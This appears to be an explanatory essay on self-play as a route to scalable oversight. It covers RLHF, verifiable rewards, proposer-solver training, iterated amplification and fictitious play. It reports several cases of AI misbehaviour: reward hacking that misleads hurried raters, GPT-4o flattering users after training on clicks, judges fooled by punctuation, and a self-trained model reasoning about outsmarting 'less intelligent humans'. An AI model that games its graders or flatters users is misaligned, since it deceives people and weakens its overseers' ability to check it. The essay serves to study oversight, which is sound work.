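# Self-play as a route to scalable oversight: how far AI systems can train on tasks that humans no longer check

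## What self-play is, and what humans still supply

In self-play, an AI system trains on games, tasks or disputes with itself or with copies of itself. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) traces the idea to Arthur Samuel, whose 1959 paper described a checkers program that played against itself. According to *SPADE* (2026), Gerald Tesauro trained the backgammon program TD-Gammon by self-play in the 1990s, and later teams scaled the method up to the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II. More recently, researchers have applied it to language models. One copy of a model might set a maths problem that another copy tries to solve, or two copies might argue in front of a judge.

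Self-play is attractive because ordinary training needs people to write tasks and check answers. People are slow and expensive, and they make mistakes when checking hard enough tasks. A system that makes its own tasks and gets its grades from a source other than a person could in principle keep learning after its supervisors can no longer follow the work. How far it can learn this way depends a great deal on where the grades come from.

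### Reward, and raters who get it wrong

Reinforcement learning trains a system by having it try actions and scoring them. The system is called a *policy*, and it assigns probabilities to the actions it could take next in a given situation. The score is a number called the *reward*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for a language model. Trainers present a prompt, the model writes responses, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely.

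*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar et al., 2025) weights each response in the training update by its advantage, $A(y) = r(y) - \bar r$, where $r(y)$ is the response's reward and $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward on that prompt. Suppose a model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice, with reward 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The average is 0.25, so each right answer gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, so useful tasks are those the model solves sometimes but not always.

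Human opinion is a standard source of reward for chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a sample of outputs, a separate network (the reward model) learns to imitate their judgments, and the policy trains against the reward model. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish whether an output is correct, whether a rater short of time would call it correct, and what score the reward model gives it. Training directly optimizes only the reward model's score. *Reward hacking* means raising that score by exploiting errors in the grading instead of doing the intended task.

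Wen and colleagues tested this with ordinary raters, who had three minutes to assess an answer about a long story or ten minutes to assess a program. After RLHF, the raters approved the model's outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, though correctness barely rose. But *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) reports serious faults in the set-up. The training code cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable, and the reward model never received the story. When the critics fixed these faults and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. However, they reran only one of the settings and did not repeat the human study. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they think the experiments show little about whether,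 or how far, models act on it under standard RLHF.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, with a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI said that several changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the clicks had probably made the problem worse. The automated evaluations and a trial with a small group of users had looked good, but some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

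Experts who know they are looking for mistakes also miss many. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk about work at OpenAI, Leike (2024) described using small models to label data for larger ones, as stand-ins for people supervising a system more capable than they are. When the task was to predict which responses people prefer, the large models ended up little better than the small ones. If models become more capable than their human raters, RLHF might likewise leave much of their ability unused. Leike called this an analogy, not a proof, because humans are not small models.

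### Oversight, checkers and judges

*Scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to fix this by keeping supervision reliable when the system is more capable than its supervisors. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the aim as protocols that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one, and lists debate and self-critique among the proposals. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two older definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined the problem as making good use of limited human oversight. Bowman and colleagues (2022) defined it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. Hiring more raters helps when supervisors lack time, but much less when they lack skill.

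*Ground truth* is the correct answer to a question, regardless of what any grader says. It can exist without anyone knowing it. One of Leike's examples is whether a person came to harm at some point in the long record of an AI agent's actions. That question has a correct answer, but there is no answer key to check against.

Much of the argument about self-play depends on the difference between two kinds of grader. A *checker* is a program that tests an answer by fixed rules, such as a Python interpreter that runs code, or the proof assistant Lean, which accepts a formal proof only if every step follows. A *judge* is a person or a model that grades by judgement and can be persuaded or fooled, sometimes very easily. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites model judges that rewarded responses consisting only of punctuation.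 A checker can't be persuaded, but it tests only what its rules cover. A program can pass every test and still fail on a case that no one thought to include, and Lean can certify a proof of a formal statement that doesn't match what the mathematician meant.

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) is training on tasks whose answers a program can test or compare with a known answer.

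### Three forms of self-play

In *symmetric* self-play, a player plays against a copy of itself, often an earlier version, in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned this way. The rules determine who won, so nobody has to grade the moves, and the opponent gets stronger as the player does.

In *asymmetric* self-play, one copy, the proposer, sets tasks and the other, the solver, attempts them. The method started in navigation and robotics. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) describes a robotics version in which the proposer earned a reward whenever the solver failed. That rule alone rewards impossible tasks, so systems for language models usually adjust it. *CompassPlay* (2026) sets out a common scheme. The solver attempts each task several times, a checker marks each attempt right or wrong, and $s$ is the fraction marked right. The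 proposer earns $1 - s$, or nothing if the solver always or never succeeds. For example, it earns 0.875 for a task solved once in eight attempts and 0.5 for one solved half the time. As the solver improves, old tasks earn less and the proposer has to find harder ones. The result is a *self-generated curriculum*, a sequence of training tasks that the system makes and adjusts to what it can almost do.

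The *argumentative* form is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate* for questions too complicated for a person to judge directly. Two models take turns making short statements, and a human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One side wins and the other loses, as in Go, but because the human's judgment determines the winner, a model can win by exploiting the judge's weaknesses.

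### One puzzle, four ways of training on it

Take a short Python program that receives a list of numbers, drops any repeats and returns the sum of what remains. Given the list 3, 3, 5, what does it return? The answer is 8. A reader who overlooks the step about repeats will say 11. (In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao, Wu and colleagues had a model set itself puzzles of this general kind.)

| Training method | Who sets the puzzle | Where the answer comes from | Who grades | Who decides when to stop |
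|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating | People | Nobody has to write it down | Raters, then a reward model that imitates them | Developers, from evaluations and user trials |
| RLVR | People | People store it with the puzzle | A program compares answers | Developers, often with held-out problems |
| Proposer and solver with a checker | The model | Python runs the program | Python compares answers | Researchers, who set the length of the run |
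| The model's own grades | Usually people | The model's most common answer | Agreement with that answer | Researchers, ideally with a few human-checked answers |

The outcome for the wrong answer, 11, differs from row to row. A hurried rater may approve it if the explanation reads well. Under RLVR, it scores zero if whoever wrote the answer key was careful.

In the proposer–solver version, the model writes both the program and the list. Python runs the program to confirm that the puzzle works and to get the answer. A filter, which *Survive or Collapse* (2026) calls a *data gate*, determines whether the puzzle enters the training pool. The model then sees the puzzle without the answer and predicts it. A prediction of 11 again scores zero, although no person has looked at the puzzle.

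A model that trains on its own grades can reinforce its own mistakes. Shafayat and colleagues have a model answer each question 32 times and treat the most common answer as correct. If 20 of those attempts give the same wrong answer, training reinforces it. The method still works surprisingly well at first, because the majority is right more often than a single attempt. On one of their three training sets, though, accuracy on fresh problems peaked after roughly 400 to 600 training steps and then fell, while the reward the model gave itself jumped. By the end, it gave nearly the same final answer to every question. Shafayat and colleagues suggest using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop. Humans would then supply only a handful of answers, but the run would depend on them to stop in time. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that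 such rewards eventually failed for every model tested except one specialised in maths. Even that model held up only under majority voting, and it collapsed after about 200 steps when its reward was its own confidence.

### What "no human data" leaves in

Zhao and colleagues write that their approach "requires no human supervision". In the sense they intend, this is fair: no person wrote the training puzzles or their answers. People did supply:

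- the base model, already pretrained, and the prompts that tell it how to propose and solve
- the Python interpreter, and a list of software packages that proposed programs may not use
- the rule that a program must give the same output when run twice
- the three types of puzzle (predict the output, find an input, write the program)
- the reward formula, with penalties for bad formatting
- one starter program, which returns whatever it receives and which the researchers say they could have left out
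- the benchmarks that measured success

Some of these choices matter a lot. The same method raised the average benchmark score by 10.2 points for one 7-billion-parameter model and by 3.2 points for an 8-billion-parameter model from another family. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the method still needs oversight.

Other systems with similar labels also depend on people in some way. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains a search agent with no human-written questions or answers, but its proposer and solver both start from an existing language model and rely on an outside search environment. In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, the model writes the questions, but a person picks the topic, such as arithmetic.

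Yang and colleagues offer a tidier way to describe who still does what. They use two axes. The *reward axis* concerns where the feedback comes from, and the *experience axis* concerns who determines the tasks and environments that the model learns from. Along these they place five levels:

- **L0:** each training item comes with an answer, preference or judgement from a person.
- **L1:** human criteria go into a reusable grader, such as a reward model, which scores many outputs.
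- **L2:** rewards come mainly from other sources, such as the model's confidence, agreement among its answers, available references or the outcome of running something. The tasks still come largely from outside.
- **L3:** the system also generates, finds or reorganises its tasks and environments as it learns, while people set broad goals, constraints and starting conditions.
- **L4:** feedback, tasks and the model adapt together in a lasting loop, and people concentrate on intent, safety constraints and independent oversight. Yang and colleagues describe this level as an idealisation.

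The levels classify sources of supervision, not whole training pipelines. RLHF covers both L0 and L1, because people supply the preferences and a reward model then reuses them. RLVR with a human answer for every puzzle counts as L0 even though a program does all the marking, because each new puzzle needs a new answer from a person. The survey classifies the rewards and tasks in *Absolute Zero* as coming from within the learning loop, and the environment as fixed from outside.

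A higher level does not mean a better method. Majority voting is at L2 and RLVR with a human answer key is at L0, but the answer key provides a much more trustworthy grade. Yang and colleagues state explicitly that the ladder does not measure capability, reliability or alignment (roughly, whether a system does what people intend).

Any self-play system raises two questions. Does its capability grow, as measured by tests it did not write? And does it still behave as its makers intended, including in situations that no test covers? A good answer to one is weak evidence about the other. The 8-billion-parameter model that gained 3.2 points also wrote in its reasoning that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues saw several worrying passages from this model. A few such passages don't establish what a system will do, but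 the reward depended on correct answers, suitable puzzles and proper formatting, so it did nothing to discourage them.

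## The argument that training can go beyond what humans check

The case for self-play as a way past human supervision comes mostly from position papers, which argue from earlier successes and from definitions. Put together, it has five premises:

1. Tasks and labels written by people run out, or stop teaching a strong system anything.
2. A system can make its own tasks at the edge of its ability.
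3. Grades can be reliable without a human answer for every task.
4. Gains accumulate over many rounds of training.
5. Skill gained on gradable tasks carries over to the tasks people care about.

If all five premises hold, a system can overtake its supervisors at work that matters to them without anyone checking individual answers. Premise 1 gives the reason to try this. Premises 2 to 4 are enough to produce a superhuman player of a well-defined game. Extending the result to medicine or economic policy depends on premise 5, which is probably the weakest. All five could also be true of a system that doesn't behave as its makers intended.

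### Premise 1: human tasks and labels run out

The best-known statement of this argument is *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, by the reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton (2025). They argue that developers have used up most of the human data that could still improve a strong system, or soon will. They also argue that human data is limited regardless of quantity, since it can't contain a theorem that nobody has proved. And if an expert decides in advance whether an action is good, the system can't learn a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate, which they call an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance.

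People usually illustrate the shortage with a projection by the research group Epoch AI, which the technology news site The Next Web reports in a 2026 article on Sutton's criticism of training on data made by models. Epoch expects developers to use up the whole stock of public human text, roughly 300 trillion tokens (word fragments), between 2026 and 2032. The projection covers only text, and a company that runs out of web pages can still pay mathematicians to write new problems. People can also recognise solutions that they couldn't have found, so the limit is what raters can judge, which is often well above what they can do themselves.

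Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) make a more careful version of the claim in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. They accept that a fixed dataset good enough to produce superhuman AI could exist, but think nobody is likely to collect it efficiently in advance, because people seldom record how ideas develop and because which example is useful next depends on what the system has already learned. On this reading, premise 1 is about the cost of collecting data. It would be false if models kept improving well past expert level on fresh human-written tasks and each gain cost no more than the last.

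### What a closed system needs in order to improve

In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, Schaul (2024) asks how far a system could get on its own if people stopped supplying data. He imagines an agent learning inside a closed system, with nothing coming in or going out. An observer outside measures how well the agent performs but can't send that assessment back in. The agent therefore has to learn from a stand-in, such as a reward function or a critic, that its designers put inside the system at the start. Schaul thinks such an agent could master any capability if three conditions hold.

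The first is feedback, which has to be both informative and aligned. Informative feedback is frequent enough, and has little enough noise, for the agent to learn from it in the time available. Aligned feedback matches what the observer wants, and must continue to do so as the agent changes. Schaul thinks the most common failure is a badly designed reward that becomes exploitable over time. Reinforcement learning is good at using feedback to correct behaviour, but it can't correct the feedback itself.

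The second condition is coverage, which means the agent has to keep producing experience across everything the observer cares about, without knowing what the observer will test. The agent's own actions determine what data it sees, so it can drift into a narrow range of experience and stay there. Good feedback doesn't guarantee coverage, because the agent might never try the behaviour that a critic would correctly rank highest.

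The third is scale, meaning enough computing power and memory. Schaul mostly sets it aside, arguing that reinforcement learning has tended to work with enough of both and that both keep growing.

Schaul's example is a system for finding a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproved when he wrote. The system contains an agent, the proof checker Lean, a collection of theorems and conjectures, and an initially empty collection of lemmas (smaller results that help to prove larger ones). The agent earns +1 whenever Lean accepts a new proof of one of the theorems or conjectures. It can also write its own lemmas, and over time it may learn to write reusable ones. The observer cares only whether the system has found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Schaul points out that maths makes the example too easy, because Lean solves most of the feedback problem.

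In this example, a system can keep improving with no new information because the axioms already determine which statements follow from them, and finding out which ones do takes work. It's less clear how a system studying chemistry could keep improving this way, since some of what it needs to know is outside the system. Schaul presents the three conditions as sufficient in his abstract and as necessary in the body of the paper, but he proves neither claim. He also says that he is ignoring near-term feasibility.

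### Premise 2: tasks at the edge of ability

A system that sets its own tasks has to avoid both repetition and noise. Hughes and colleagues give a definition that rules out both. An observer watches a system produce a series of things (moves, designs, proofs) and tries to predict them. Write $\ell(t,T)$ for the observer's error in predicting item $T$ after seeing the first $t$ items. The system is *novel* if, for an observer who stops learning at any point $t$, there is always a harder item to come:

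$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

It is *learnable* if seeing more of the history always helps, so that for any $t<t'<T$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

Hughes and colleagues call a system *open-ended* for an observer if what it produces is both novel and learnable to that observer. A television showing random static soon stops being novel, because the observer learns the distribution. If someone keeps switching the set to arbitrary new kinds of static, the output stays novel but isn't learnable, because the old channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

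One way to get both properties is to keep adjusting the difficulty of tasks so that they stay hard but learnable. Hughes and colleagues describe AdA, an agent that trained in a simulated 3D world with about 25 billion possible task variants. Its training favoured the tasks it could learn most from, and it gradually learned to handle tasks it had not trained on. In another system, POET, a population of agents trained in changing environments and moved between them. Some eventually solved environments that direct training could not.

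However, AdA's novelty began to level off after about a month of training. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to the limited variety of its tasks and the size of its network. They expect POET to plateau too, once its agents can handle every terrain that its format allows. So a proposer can only generate tasks within a space that someone has provided. This is less restrictive for language models, which can write tasks about almost anything. Schaul suggests that an agent could even write new games for itself, but acknowledges that nobody knows what feedback would keep the choice of games on course.

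Premise 2 would be doubtful if runs kept levelling off in this way even as researchers enlarged both the model and the range of tasks it could write. The main sign would be that the proposer's tasks still looked suitably hard while scores on outside tests stayed flat.

### Premise 3: grades without a human answer for each task

Training can already go beyond what humans check in formal maths, because Lean can verify a proof that nobody has read. People disagree about how much else can work this way.

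Silver and Sutton think that much of training can go beyond what humans check. They want to replace human prejudgement with *grounded* rewards, which measure what an action led to. An expert who reads a cake recipe and predicts that the cake will be good is prejudging it, whereas someone who eats the cake and reports on the taste is giving grounded feedback. A health assistant could learn from heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from exam results. Since no single measurement captures what a user wants, they suggest a learned reward function that picks and combines measurements to suit the user's goal, and that changes when the user is dissatisfied. People would then give a little feedback to adjust the reward function, and most of the training signal would come from the measurements.

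Schaul proposes using many *language games*, such as debate. Each is a set of rules for a conversation that ends with a score for each player. Writing one scoring rule for everything people value is hard, but writing a reliable one for a narrow game is much easier. Another critic then only has to decide which games are worth playing, and it can wait to see how each turns out before deciding.

A reward can be grounded and still be the wrong one. Silver and Sutton's list of grounded signals includes likes, sales and profit. The thumbs-up clicks that OpenAI linked to GPT-4o's flattery were also grounded, since users were reacting to answers they had received. A tutor that learns from exam results may get very good at preparing people for exams without teaching them the subject well. Silver and Sutton expect that people would notice such problems and adjust the reward, much as they change a target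 when colleagues start gaming it, though they accept that this is not guaranteed to work. But people can only correct problems they can see. If the system's actions are too complicated to follow, people face the original oversight problem again when they judge the reward, with fewer judgements to make but more depending on each.

Premise 3 can be tested fairly in fields where outcomes become known only later, such as forecasting or drug development. If a system's grades rose each round but its forecasts came true no more often, the grading would have failed. If that happened in most fields without a checker, premise 3 would hold only for games, code and formal maths.

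### Premise 4: gains accumulate

Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves theorems in Lean. It started with around 100,000 human-written formal proofs, then generated about 100 million more through its own attempts. In 2024 it became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They also say that AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by self-play, has "potentially unlimited" scalability in network size, amount of experience and thinking time.

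Many people's first worry about this kind of training is *model collapse*. The Next Web summarises a 2024 *Nature* paper by Shumailov and colleagues, who found that models degrade when they train repeatedly on their own output. It also cites work by Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and co-authors, who found that collapse occurs when synthetic data replaces human data, but not when the two accumulate together. We can't infer much about AlphaProof from either result, because Lean rejects its failed proofs. This filtering adds information that a model trained on its own unfiltered output would lack.

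Grading errors are a more serious worry for this premise than copying, because each round starts from the mistakes that the last one reinforced. Capacity also matters, because the parts of an agent that stay fixed limit how good it can become, as Schaul notes.

Premise 4 would fail if gains stopped after a few rounds despite accurate grades, fresh tasks and a bigger network. It would also look much weaker if many rounds of training only made the model reliable at tasks the base model could already do on one attempt in a hundred.

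### Premise 5: skill carries over

Silver and Sutton mention one reason for optimism, the hypothesis that a single simple reward might be enough to produce broad intelligence. In a complicated environment, even a simple goal can require many different skills. Dwarkesh Patel makes a more empirical case in his interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), pointing out that language models have gone from struggling with basic sums to solving many kinds of olympiad problems. Coding agents have also got better at choosing designs that developers like, even though many different designs would meet the specification.

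Sutton is unconvinced. Earlier in the interview, Patel asked whether reinforcement learning had ever shown the transfer that a general agent would need, and Sutton answered, "We're not seeing transfer anywhere." He responds to Patel's examples by saying that the usual training procedure finds a solution to the training problems, but nothing in it favours a solution that also works on other problems. When a model does generalise well, he thinks it's because researchers kept adjusting things until it did. This is compatible with Patel's examples, since skills may well carry over without any method that ensures it. But if Sutton is right about the cause, people are still doing some of what premise 5 attributes to training.

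The history of game-playing AI is also evidence against easy transfer to other tasks. Silver and Sutton themselves say that game-playing agents never moved from closed problems with exact rewards to open-ended ones. Hughes and colleagues add that self-play like AlphaGo's can't by itself produce science that combines ideas from distant fields. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) describes a gap between settings where trying an action takes few resources, such as Go and competitive programming, and settings where it takes many, such as robotics and machine-learning engineering. Better simulators might narrow that gap, but some of the delay would remain because drug trials, for example, would still take time to run.

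Researchers could test premise 5 by training a model heavily on maths and code, then measuring its performance on a task such as legal advice or research planning. Experts would have to spend days grading each answer or wait for the outcome, because a model can become more convincing to quick raters without becoming more correct. Large gains in maths and code but none on the other task would refute the premise.

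### Sutton on synthetic data

Sutton agrees that AI has to get beyond human data, but doesn't think model-generated data is the way to do it. With Silver, he wrote that a stronger agent will quickly outgrow any fixed procedure for generating data. In 2026 he called the industry's turn to synthetic data "a big mistake", according to The Next Web. He said synthetic data can't supply, for example, other people's minds or a physical world too complicated for any simulation to capture more than a tiny part of it. The Next Web also reports the objection that someone has to decide what data to generate, which brings back the human judgement that self-generated data was meant to replace.

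The *big world hypothesis* underlies this argument. Khurram Javed, who later founded a company with Sutton, explained it in a talk listed in Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023*. The hypothesis is that for many problems, the world is so much larger than the agent that the agent couldn't represent the best way to act even with infinite data. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) gives a formal version, in which the agent is part of its environment and so remains constrained however much capacity it has. If the hypothesis is right, an agent can't finish learning in a simulator before it is deployed and has to keep learning while it works. The abstract of Sutton's talk *The Oak Architecture* describes an agent designed to do this. All its parts learn continually, and it sets its own subtasks.

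Sutton does not object to self-play as such. He told Patel that AlphaZero improved on its predecessor by dropping human knowledge and learning from experience alone. For a Go program, the simulator is the world it acts in. He also treats maths as a special case, closer to working out the consequences of assumptions than to learning how the world behaves. His objections therefore mostly don't apply to Schaul's Riemann example. They apply mainly to premise 5, and to premise 2 wherever a model writes tasks about people or physical things. For example, a proposer can invent a patient with a set of symptoms, but only real patients can show whether the treatment works.

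Sutton was also more hostile to language models when speaking to Patel than in his paper with Silver. The paper presents AlphaProof and the reasoning models of the Chinese company DeepSeek as early signs of a shift to learning from experience. Speaking to Patel, Sutton rejected the idea that a language model is a good starting point for such learning. He conceded that starting from human knowledge need not be harmful in principle, but said that in practice it had always turned out badly.

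### Iterated amplification, the version meant for oversight

Everyone in this debate accepts that such systems would be harder to supervise. Silver and Sutton expect that people will have fewer chances to intervene and will find the systems' reasoning harder to interpret. Hughes and colleagues argue that once people can't understand what a system produces, it is no longer open-ended for them, and they can't guide it in an informed way.

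Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, had already proposed using a similar loop for the supervision itself. In *iterated amplification*, people don't write down a reward and let the system loose on it. Each round instead uses the current model to help a person answer harder questions, and the next model learns from those answers. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe the loop like this:

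1. A person takes a hard question and breaks it into smaller ones. Copies of the current model, $X$, answer these, and the person combines their answers. The person and the copies together are $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$, where $H$ is the human.
2. A second model, $H'$, learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, so that the person doesn't have to do it every time.
3. $H'$ and copies of $X$ answer a large number of questions.
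4. $X$ trains to give the same answers by itself, in one go. The improved $X$ then takes its place in step 1.

At first $X$ answers at random and the person does everything. Once $X$ can manage easy questions, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones, and so on. Christiano and colleagues give the example of comparing two designs for a city's transit system. Copies of $X$ might estimate construction costs, look for risks and work out which groups of passengers each design serves badly. The person then decides how much each of these matters, and that judgment expresses the goal, so nobody has to write a formula for a good transit system.

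Christiano (2017) makes the comparison with DeepMind's Go program in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*. In AlphaGo Zero, a network quickly suggests moves, and a slower search uses the network to find better ones. Training the network to predict the search's choices makes the next search stronger.

| | AlphaGo Zero | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | A network that suggests moves and predicts the winner | The model answering alone |
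| Slower, stronger procedure | A tree search of 1,600 steps per move | A person splitting the question among copies of the model |
| What the learner trains to match | The search's choice of move, and the winner of the game | The combined answer |
| Outside check | The rules determine who won | None |

The person and the copies therefore take the place of search. Christiano hopes that if this step makes a model more capable while keeping it aligned, repeating it could produce a very capable, aligned model. He thinks letting a well-intentioned model think for longer might meet this condition, but he doesn't think tree search towards a simple goal in the real world would.

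Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five small computational problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network. It learned them almost as fast as ordinary training on the correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written program did the splitting in place of a person, and they acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can break up interesting real-world questions. The method depends on a person and several copies of the model doing at least a little better than one copy alone, because otherwise the next model would have nothing to learn from them.

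Errors could build up in the last row of the table. In the experiments, the model was always less accurate than the team it was imitating. Each extra level of splitting also lowered the team's accuracy, because the team needed several correct answers from the level below. One problem was to apply a shuffle of 64 items up to 63 times, which the program split into two halves, then halved again. Suppose that each round of imitation spoiled 1% of the answers, independently, and none were repaired. The model would be right 99% of the time when the shuffle was applied two or three times, and $0.99^{31}$, or about 73%, of the time when it was applied 32 or more times. The real runs could do better, partly because the program could return a question mark when the answers it received were inconsistent.

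Mistakes that all the copies share would be harder to catch. If every copy underestimates construction costs, the person gets the same wrong figure from each of them, and the next model learns it. By contrast, a Go program that misjudges a position tends to lose games because of it. Christiano conceded, in the comments under his post, that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than amplification and more likely to be stable.

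The imitation step also carries a risk. The new model learns to match the team's answers, possibly by a completely different method, so it might behave differently on questions unlike those in training. One commenter on Christiano's post thought making this step safe was the hardest part of the approach. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of such proposals, complains in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* that answers to his individual objections tend to make other difficulties worse.

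In *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor*, Alex Mennen (2018) points out a further limit of the comparison with Go. People usually measure a Go program on a single scale, without separating how capable it is from whether it does what they want. AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that a loop of this kind can make a system more capable, but we can't learn from it whether the loop would keep a system aligned, because winning was all anyone wanted from a Go program.

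## What has been proved about self-play and weak judges

Some kinds of self-play come with mathematical guarantees. The oldest come from game theory and help explain why self-play works in Go but can cycle through strategies without improving in other games. More recent results concern how much a model can gain by checking its own answers, and how hard a question a limited judge can settle by watching two stronger players argue. Real training usually meets only some of the assumptions behind these theorems, so the guarantees may not apply to it.

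### Two players with opposed interests

In a *two-player zero-sum game*, one player wins exactly what the other loses. Let $A_{ij}$ be the amount the first player wins when she picks option $i$ and her opponent picks option $j$. Both may choose at random, so let $x$ and $y$ be the probabilities they give to their options. Her average winnings are then $x^\top A y$. The mathematician John von Neumann proved that

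$$\max_x \min_y x^\top A y = \min_y \max_x x^\top A y = v.$$

The left-hand expression is the most she can secure if her opponent knows her probabilities and replies as well as possible. The middle expression is the lowest average he can hold her to. Both equal $v$, the *minimax value* of the game. A pair of strategies that achieves this value is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

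In a game like this, an equilibrium strategy averages at least $v$ against every opponent, including opponents that never appeared in training. Any other strategy falls short against somebody, and its *exploitability* measures how far short:

$$v - \min_y x^\top A y.$$

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the value is 0 and the equilibrium is to play each option a third of the time. A player who always picks rock has an exploitability of 1, because an opponent who always plays paper wins every round. If she picks rock half the time and the other two a quarter each, her exploitability is 0.25, because the same opponent wins half the rounds and loses a quarter.

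The simplest self-play trains each new player to beat the latest one. In rock-paper-scissors, starting from rock, this produces paper, then scissors, then rock again. The players never improve, and each has an exploitability of 1. But a chart of wins against the previous version would look like steady progress, because every player beats the one before it.

*Fictitious play*, which Brown proposed around 1950, changes the opponent. At each step the player picks the best reply to the average of all past play. Here is how it goes for a player that starts with rock and trains against its own record, with ties going to the option it hasn't just been playing:

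| Rounds | Move | Record so far (rock, paper, scissors) | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 2–3 | Paper | 1, 2, 0 | 1/3 |
| 4–6 | Scissors | 1, 2, 3 | 1/6 |
| 7–9 | Rock | 4, 2, 3 | 1/9 |
| 10–12 | Paper | 4, 5, 3 | 1/12 |

After round 3, for instance, the record holds one rock and two papers. Against it, scissors would win twice and lose once, and paper would win once and tie twice. Both have one more win than losses, so the tie rule picks scissors. The best reply to the record always has this margin of one, however long the record gets, so the exploitability after $t$ rounds is $1/t$.

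The moves never settle down, and only their average frequencies approach a third each. A team that trained this way and then deployed the newest player would get none of the benefit. It would have to deploy the average, for example by storing old versions and picking one at random for each game. DeepMind used a related method, prioritised fictitious self-play, to train its StarCraft program AlphaStar, according to *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* (2019).

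Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages approach equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game, but her proof guarantees only a very slow rate. If the players have $m$ and $n$ options, the rate is $t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$, where $t$ is the number of rounds (Wang, *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, 2025). With ten options each, cutting the exploitability to a tenth could take $10^{18}$ times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the true rate was $t^{-1/2}$, which would reduce that factor to 100. Daskalakis and Pan found a counterexample in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014), but it relied on breaking ties in the least helpful way. Wang found a game with ten options per player and no ties after the first step in which the rate is only $t^{-1/3}$, a factor of 1,000. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious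 Play* (2026) proves that the exponent can be arbitrarily close to zero. A proof of convergence therefore doesn't guarantee that a training run will get close to equilibrium within a realistic budget.

These proofs also assume that the player always finds the exact best reply, whereas training a network finds only a somewhat better one, if it finds one at all. Nobody can compute the exploitability of a Go program, since that would mean searching over every possible opponent. Developers test against the opponents they have, and this missed weaknesses that later let researchers train attackers to beat Go programs far stronger than the attackers were.

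### When beating the latest opponent isn't progress

Chess and Go programs did improve by playing their latest versions, so the rock-paper-scissors cycle can't be the whole story. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, work out what separates the two cases. Let $\phi(v,w)$ be the probability that agent $v$ beats agent $w$, minus one half. A game is *transitive* if every agent has a rating $f$ and results depend only on the difference:

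$$\phi(v,w) = f(v) - f(w).$$

A symmetric two-player zero-sum game is *cyclic* if each agent's wins and losses cancel out over the whole set of opponents. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every such game is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one.

For example, suppose A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time, and A and C split their games evenly. Then $\phi(A,B)$ and $\phi(B,C)$ are 0.3 and $\phi(A,C)$ is 0. Averaging each agent's results over all three agents gives ratings of 0.1 for A, 0 for B and −0.1 for C. Going by the ratings alone, A is the best agent and should beat C by 0.2, but $\phi(A,C)$ is actually 0. The difference comes from a cyclic part, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 0.2.

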